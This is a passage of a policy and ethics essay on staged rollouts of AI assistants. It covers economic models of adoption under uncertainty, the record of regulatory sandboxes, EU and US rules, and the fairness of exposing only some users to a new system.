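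These periods depend heavily on the chosen numbers, and the argument for delay also depends on how people learn. In this model, people learn about the risk as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, so they can gain information by waiting.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harm shows up only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people who have it. Early use therefore has the extra benefit of helping society decide whether to continue.

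The table applies Gans's model to the running example, with two periods that count equally. The new assistant gives each user 1 unit of benefit per period and, in the worst case, also causes 5 units of harm. The entries show how likely the worst case can be before the company should change its first-period decision. The last row assumes that the company will learn whether the worst case is true by waiting one period.

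| How the company learns | If it can withdraw the assistant | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | Everyone below 20%, otherwise nobody | Everyone below 20%, otherwise nobody |
| Through use | Everyone below 33%, otherwise nobody | Everyone below 11%, some users from 11 to 23%, otherwise nobody |
| Over time, without use | Everyone below 20%, otherwise wait | Everyone below 11%, otherwise wait |

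Gans's January 2024 draft contains algebra errors in two of the final formulas, so these figures come from his underlying welfare equations.

If a company can learn how harmful an assistant is only by releasing it, and can withdraw it later, the company should accept a higher risk. At a 33 percent chance of the worst case, a full release loses an average of two thirds of a unit per user in the first period. It gains the same average amount in the second, when the company continues only if the assistant has proved harmless. If the company cannot withdraw the assistant, a harmful one keeps doing damage after everyone knows about it. A partial release can then be best, because it reveals something about the harm while limiting how much becomes permanent.

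The two papers therefore differ on whether harm appears without use and on whether a release is reversible. Another important difference is how much they assume a small group reveals. In Gans's model, a release to 2.5 percent of people has a 2.5 percent chance of revealing a harm, so small tests are nearly useless. In an example from Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a group of that size has a 50 percent chance of producing information, so a limited test is worthwhile.

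When a company hosts its AI system and the harm is fairly common, it can learn a lot from a small random group of users and withdraw the system if the results are bad. This supports an early but limited release. None of these models includes harms that develop only after months of use. Such harms are a reason to release the system to a small group early and wait before expanding.

Acemoglu and Lensman also consider limits on particular uses of a technology. Firms may adopt it first where it is profitable but harmful to society, such as for spreading disinformation on social media. A uniform tax cannot change that order if firms bear little of the harm from the most harmful uses. A regulator that knows roughly which uses are most harmful can do better than no regulation by barring them until the risk has fallen.

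### The record of regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies try a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. The UK's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology in 2016. By 2023, there were about 100 sandbox programmes worldwide.

*Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) found that, after a decade of experience, there is little evidence that regulatory sandboxes work. The best-known study found that British firms in the sandbox raised more capital, about 15 percent more according to Koh and Sanguanmoo's summary. Such studies measure benefits to the firms. They do not show whether consumers were better off or regulators made better rules, and the British study warns against drawing that conclusion from its results.

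Allen also doubts how much regulators learn from sandboxes. Companies apply to join and regulators choose among them, so regulators learn nothing about companies that already follow the rules or that deny the rules apply to them. This is the same problem as testing a system on volunteers. Regulators may also start to promote the companies they have selected and become less willing to share bad news about them.

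Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report said they had significantly underestimated the resources they would need to run a sandbox. A programme for testing products in several countries received 38 applications, but only two firms reached live testing. In Canada, a study of sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading found that regulators often acted on unfamiliar risks only after consumers had suffered serious harm.

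Allen's criticism applies most directly to sandboxes that relax the rules. Financial sandboxes let companies do things that the law would otherwise forbid or make difficult, while the sandboxes in the economic models restrict companies that could otherwise release to everyone. The poor evidence for financial sandboxes leaves the case for restrictive ones mainly theoretical, but does not refute it.

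Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join one with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the EU published amendments to the Act on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. Countries now have until 2 August 2027, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The EU's AI Office may also create an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

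The European approach only partly resembles the one Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, although they see the two as close. Companies choose whether to join a sandbox, so an optimistic developer that wants a large first release can stay out. Article 57 also sets no limit on how many people a test may include. The Act has separate consent rules for some real-world tests, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to consider phased access, but neither sets the size of a stage.

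### US rules and company policies

The US government has focused on who gets a model first. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

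A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days may be enough to test whether a model can break into computer systems, but it is too short to discover harms that develop over months.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that the executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Yet within weeks of signing it, the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and had approved each of the first companies to get GPT-5.6. At the end of July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear whether the framework would be truly voluntary.

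In August, the White House said it had finished its framework for overseeing the most advanced AI on time, but did not publish it. Officials also kept secret the criteria for which models it covers, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which cites Axios. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the government limits the size of a first release or what evidence it would need to allow a wider one.

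OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focus on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The releases of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview showed that each company decides for itself when its evidence is good enough to widen access. Neither company announced a maximum number of users or a test score that would trigger the next stage.

Such policies can still prevent a dangerous release if the company applies them strictly. But they do not correct for optimism, because a company that underestimates the harm will also be too easily satisfied with its safeguards.

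Outside auditors could check developers' decisions about release size. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also has no detailed standards for what auditors must test, no penalties and no agency to supervise the companies, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. An auditor could conclude that a company is expanding access too quickly, but the accord gives no regulator the power to stop it.

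## Is it fair to expose only some people to an uncertain system?

A percentage rollout treats similar people differently. Only the first users are hurt if the new system proves harmful, but everyone else has to wait for its benefits if it proves good. Releasing it to everyone at once avoids this inequality but may harm far more people.

### Equal chances, unequal treatment

Manski distinguishes two senses of the principle that equals deserve equal treatment. A random rollout treats users equally before the draw, because each has the same chance of getting the new system, but unequally afterward, because only some get it. If the treatment is a matter of life and death, as in his x-pox example, the results are unequal too.

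In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, the new assistant seriously harms 1 percent of its users a year in the worst case. A full release exposes every user to that 1 in 100 risk. Under a 1 percent rollout, each user's risk before the draw is 1 in 10,000, so someone who fears the worst case has good reason to prefer the rollout. After the draw, however, 100,000 people face the 1 in 100 risk, and having chosen them fairly does not reduce it.

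Democracies sometimes accept an equal chance as equal treatment. The US government picks people at random for jury service, tax audits, drug tests and airport screening, and it has used lotteries for Green Cards and the Vietnam draft. But Manski acknowledges that democracies ordinarily want people to be treated equally after the draw too. For example, two Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same tax. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause is generally taken to mean that everyone in a jurisdiction lives under the same laws, rather than merely having the same chance of living under different ones.

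*Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) treats a preference for equal treatment as deontological, meaning a matter of principle rather than results. Someone who held the principle strictly would reject a random rollout even if it harmed fewer people than a full release.

The lotteries are also imperfect precedents. Courts need jurors, and a draw is a fair way to choose them. But nobody has to use an uncertain assistant, because the company could keep the old one. A draw can fairly decide who bears the risk, but the company still has to justify imposing it on anyone.

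To give users equal chances, the company must also pick a new random group for each test. If it runs 50 tests a year on 1 percent of users each, every user then has about a 39 percent chance of being in at least one. If it always uses the same 1 percent, those people bear the risk of all 50.

### Do experts have to be unsure?

The standard justification in medical ethics for giving similar patients different treatments in a trial is equipoise, meaning that experts do not know which treatment is better. Manski calls equipoise "essentially a synonym for ambiguity", so the ethical justification for trials would also support his case for fractional allocation.

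The original account, in Freedman's *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), is narrower. Freedman rejected the idea that the evidence for two treatments must be exactly balanced, which he called theoretical equipoise, because a hunch or the first pair of results can upset that balance, so hardly any trial could finish. He proposed clinical equipoise instead, which exists when the expert community has no consensus about which treatment is better. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment can still run the trial, provided she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the other.

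Freedman set two conditions for an ethical trial. It must begin in clinical equipoise, when experts disagree about which treatment is better, and its design must make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial would end that disagreement.

Ambiguity and clinical equipoise can each occur without the other. In the running example, one manager gives the best case a 90 percent chance and a colleague gives it 70 percent. Neither faces ambiguity, since each has a definite probability and a clear preference. If experts were divided in the same way, there would be clinical equipoise. There would be ambiguity without clinical equipoise if every expert agreed that the effect lies between −4 and +1, declined to give probabilities, and still preferred the old assistant because the possible loss is so large. In that case, the minimax regret rule would give the new assistant to 20 percent of users,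 while Freedman's first condition would forbid the trial.

Manski's claim therefore holds only if we treat the expert community as one decision-maker, and the range of effects it considers possible reflects its members' disagreement. Even then, ambiguity has no bearing on whether Freedman's second condition is met.

Equipoise also rests on a doctor's duty to offer each patient the best available treatment. AI companies have no such general duty. But users of an assistant that gives medical or financial advice depend on its maker's judgement much as patients depend on a doctor's, and they usually know much less about the risks than the maker does.

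A developer that profits from a release is poorly placed to judge whether equipoise exists. Its employees may be unusually optimistic, and before release few others have seen the evidence. To guard against personal bias, Freedman argued that a preference carries ethical weight only if it rests on public evidence that would convince other experts. For an AI system, the developer would show its test results to outside specialists who gain nothing from the launch and ask whether they disagree among themselves about it.

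OpenAI mishandled an honest disagreement over its GPT-4o update. User ratings conflicted with the views of expert testers. On Freedman's account, that conflict was a reason to run a trial that could settle the question, but OpenAI launched the update to everyone.

### Do people object to experiments?

Many people dislike randomised tests even when they accept everything being tested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by giving doctors a list of safety precautions. Some participants read that he prints the list on every doctor's badge, others that he hangs it on a poster in every treatment room, and the rest that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other. Participants rated his decision for appropriateness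 on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.9 for the badge, 4.4 for the poster and 2.7 for the experiment.

The researchers found the same pattern in most other settings, including the design of self-driving cars. The table shows the percentage of participants who called each decision inappropriate.

| Setting | First policy for everyone | Second policy for everyone | Experiment comparing them |
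|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 16% | 9% | 21% |
| Self-driving cars | 12% | 19% | 28% |
| Retirement plans | 19% | 19% | 37% |
| Poverty relief | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| Basic income | 21% | 19% | 22% |

In four studies, the researchers also sorted participants' explanations. Of the participants who read about an experiment, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked for consent in that case either.

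Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offered a simpler explanation in *Experimentation Aversion*. Suppose that 30 percent of people cannot eat dairy and another 30 percent cannot eat peanuts. An experiment that randomly serves a dairy or a peanut dessert is objectionable to 60 percent, even if nobody minds experiments. The first four rows of the table fit this explanation, because the objections to the two policies add up to about as much as the objections to the experiment, or more. When the three researchers estimated how each person would rate the worse of the two policies, the average across seven settings was 3.44, almost the same as the 3.48 for the experiments.

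In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each of 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five settings, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. The exception was self-driving cars. Overall, 44 percent of people ranked the experiment worst and 37 percent ranked it best.

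Later work has not settled how general the aversion is. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, disputed that it extends beyond the original scenarios. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct replication had succeeded and that the six altered versions changed too many things at once to show why their results differed.

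Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the Covid-19 pandemic (*Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*). Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent of respondents rated an experiment below both of the options it compared, and 6 to 35 percent rated it above both. Reactions were most favourable to trials of Covid drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people knew that nobody yet knew what worked. A company might therefore meet less resistance if it said plainly that it does not know how much harm its system will do.

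People can also choose a policy they don't consider the most appropriate. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about ways to help poor households replace old refrigerators. While 39 percent thought an experiment was the morally best option, 61 percent said they would choose one. When the choice could affect 200 real households, 72 percent chose the experiment. These participants could also earn money by later predicting the results, so they had a personal reason to want information.

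*Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2024) reports a representative survey of 2,114 Dutch voters, which found majority support for experiments on five of six policies. About a third worried about unequal treatment, and about a third worried about the lack of consent.

These surveys can't show whether a rollout is ethical, but they do reveal an inconsistency in objecting to a test while accepting a full launch. This matters for AI companies because giving an untested system to everyone is also an experiment, without a control group. If users deserve a say before a 1 percent test, they also deserve one before a full launch. But the participants were mostly comparing two policies they would have accepted. It is not inconsistent to object to testing an assistant that may be much worse than the old one.

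Public dislike of experiments can still lead decision-makers to make the wrong choice. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to launch uncertain programmes at scale than to introduce them gradually so that researchers could study them.

### Conditions for an acceptable rollout

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that society can learn some effects of a technology only by using it, so introducing it is a kind of experiment. His paper *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions for conducting such experiments responsibly. One is to scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. Others cover consent, monitoring, vulnerable people and compensation.

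Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act turn some of the same ideas into law. As adopted in 2024, they let developers test certain high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or education, in real conditions before putting them on the market. An authority must approve the plan, and the test can last six months and be extended once for six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent first and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. These articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July, so developers need to check the current text. A general assistant that a company releases commercially to 1 percent of its users would usually fall outside these rules.

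Informed consent matters most when the possible harm is serious. Social media platforms rarely tell users about A/B tests and do not ask for their consent, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. The usual defence, that comparing two versions of a message carries little risk, does not cover an assistant that might seriously harm 1 in 100 users a year.

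When harm rates are only partly known, the company can give users only a range for how likely a harm is. It should also disclose that it prefers the new system and profits from it, much as Freedman thought a doctor with a firm preference might have to disclose that preference. Users who refuse the new system need to be able to keep the old assistant on the same terms, because people who would otherwise lose a service they depend on have little real choice.

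Asking for consent makes the results less representative. The company can reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of users and then randomly assigning those who accept to the old or new assistant. This gives a fair comparison among willing users but leaves the effect on everyone else uncertain. For minor changes, such as a new layout, a notice and an easy way to switch back are probably enough.

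Leaving vulnerable users, such as children or people in a mental health crisis, out of the first stage protects them for a while, but if the company then releases the system to everyone, it does so without evidence of how the system affects these users. A better sequence is to start with other adults, add a small, closely watched group of vulnerable users with extra support, and only then open access to the rest. If the company cannot identify vulnerable users, it has to build the protections into everyone's version.

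A stage that cannot detect the harm exposes people to risk without showing whether the harm occurs. In the earlier example, a 1 percent stage would probably have missed a one-fifth rise in financial harm, so a smaller stage is not always more ethical. Freedman also argued that doctors must not agree to remain ignorant of early results that bear on a patient's treatment. By the same reasoning, a company should not avoid collecting harm reports because they might delay a launch. However, monitoring raises its own ethical problem if it means reading private conversations.

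Setting a stopping rule in advance protects early users from a company that decides the harm is tolerable because a launch date is approaching. The rule should limit how long the company can continue but still allow it to stop sooner. If an unexpected and severe harm appears, waiting for a planned number of cases would expose more users to that harm just to follow a statistical convention.

The company owes redress to the people harmed because a few people bear the risk while everyone gains from the knowledge. In the worst case of the running example, a year-long 1 percent rollout causes 1,000 serious harms of 500 units each. Full compensation would cost 500,000 units, which the company could spread across all 10 million users at 0.05 units each. But money cannot make up for a death, and causes are often hard to prove. If financial harm rises from 1.0 to 1.2 cases per 1,000 users, the new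 assistant causes one in six of the cases among its users, and it may be impossible to tell which. The company could pay everyone affected in full or give each person a sixth of full compensation.

Finally, the results must have a real chance of changing the decision, which is close to Freedman's second condition. A company that has already committed to a full launch in two weeks cannot justify exposing the first users by saying that it will learn from them. If the company published its criteria for stopping before the stage began, outsiders could check that the decision was still open.

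### People who never agreed, and people left out

Users cannot consent on behalf of others. In the earlier fraud example, whose numbers are also illustrative, about 950 of the 1,000 victims at the 5 percent stage never had the new assistant. Consent from every user would cover only the other 50 or so.

A random draw doesn't make this fair either, because the people who benefit from the assistant are not the ones harmed by the fraud. When a company cannot ask everyone it might harm for consent, the most plausible substitute is approval by a democratically legitimate body, which van de Poel's framework includes. Pedestrians never individually agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but elected governments can set conditions for those cars and withdraw permission. A company without such approval can at least count harm to outsiders in its harm budget and give them a way to report it and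 claim compensation.

People who are left out can lose too. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* discusses trials in Kenya and South Africa that gave money to randomly chosen people. Some of those who got nothing thought this was unfair, and the article links such unequal treatment to resentment and lower well-being. An AI company can reduce this problem more easily than a charity with a fixed budget, because it can promise access to everyone if the results are good. Unequal access becomes harder to justify the longer the company waits after the evidence has become convincing.

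Some products disadvantage the people left out, beyond making them wait. The job applicants without the assistant, for example, lost interviews to people who had it. The company could reduce this unfairness by keeping the test short or running it in a few separate places.

### Random or selected access?

A lottery prevents people from getting in through money or connections. Manski notes that treating people differently is often uncontroversial when their differences affect how they respond to the treatment. By that standard, a company can fairly give hospital security teams early access to a model that finds software flaws, because they can use it to protect others. Willingness to pay is a weaker reason, and friendship with the company's staff is not a valid one. Choosing who gets access also lets the company decide who gains power from it, so the company should publish its criteria and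 let outsiders apply.

The fairer way to choose who gets early access depends partly on whether that access is likely to be a benefit or a burden. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance at a benefit, but if early access is likely to be a burden, it is fairer to choose informed volunteers than people who would rather refuse, provided that the volunteers are not agreeing only because they have no alternative. It would be unfair, for example, to test a risky assistant on free users and then sell the finished version only to subscribers.

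The company does not know whether giving people access to an uncertain system will help or harm them. Choosing participants at random from informed volunteers deals with both possibilities, since nobody has to take part and every volunteer has the same chance of being chosen. However, this provides weaker evidence about people who did not volunteer.

Manski raises the possibility of letting people trade their assigned treatments, as draftees in the American Civil War could hire substitutes. Trading might make a lottery more popular, because people who feared the new system could pay others to take their place. But the risk would then tend to fall on those who most needed the money, and the first group would no longer be randomly selected.
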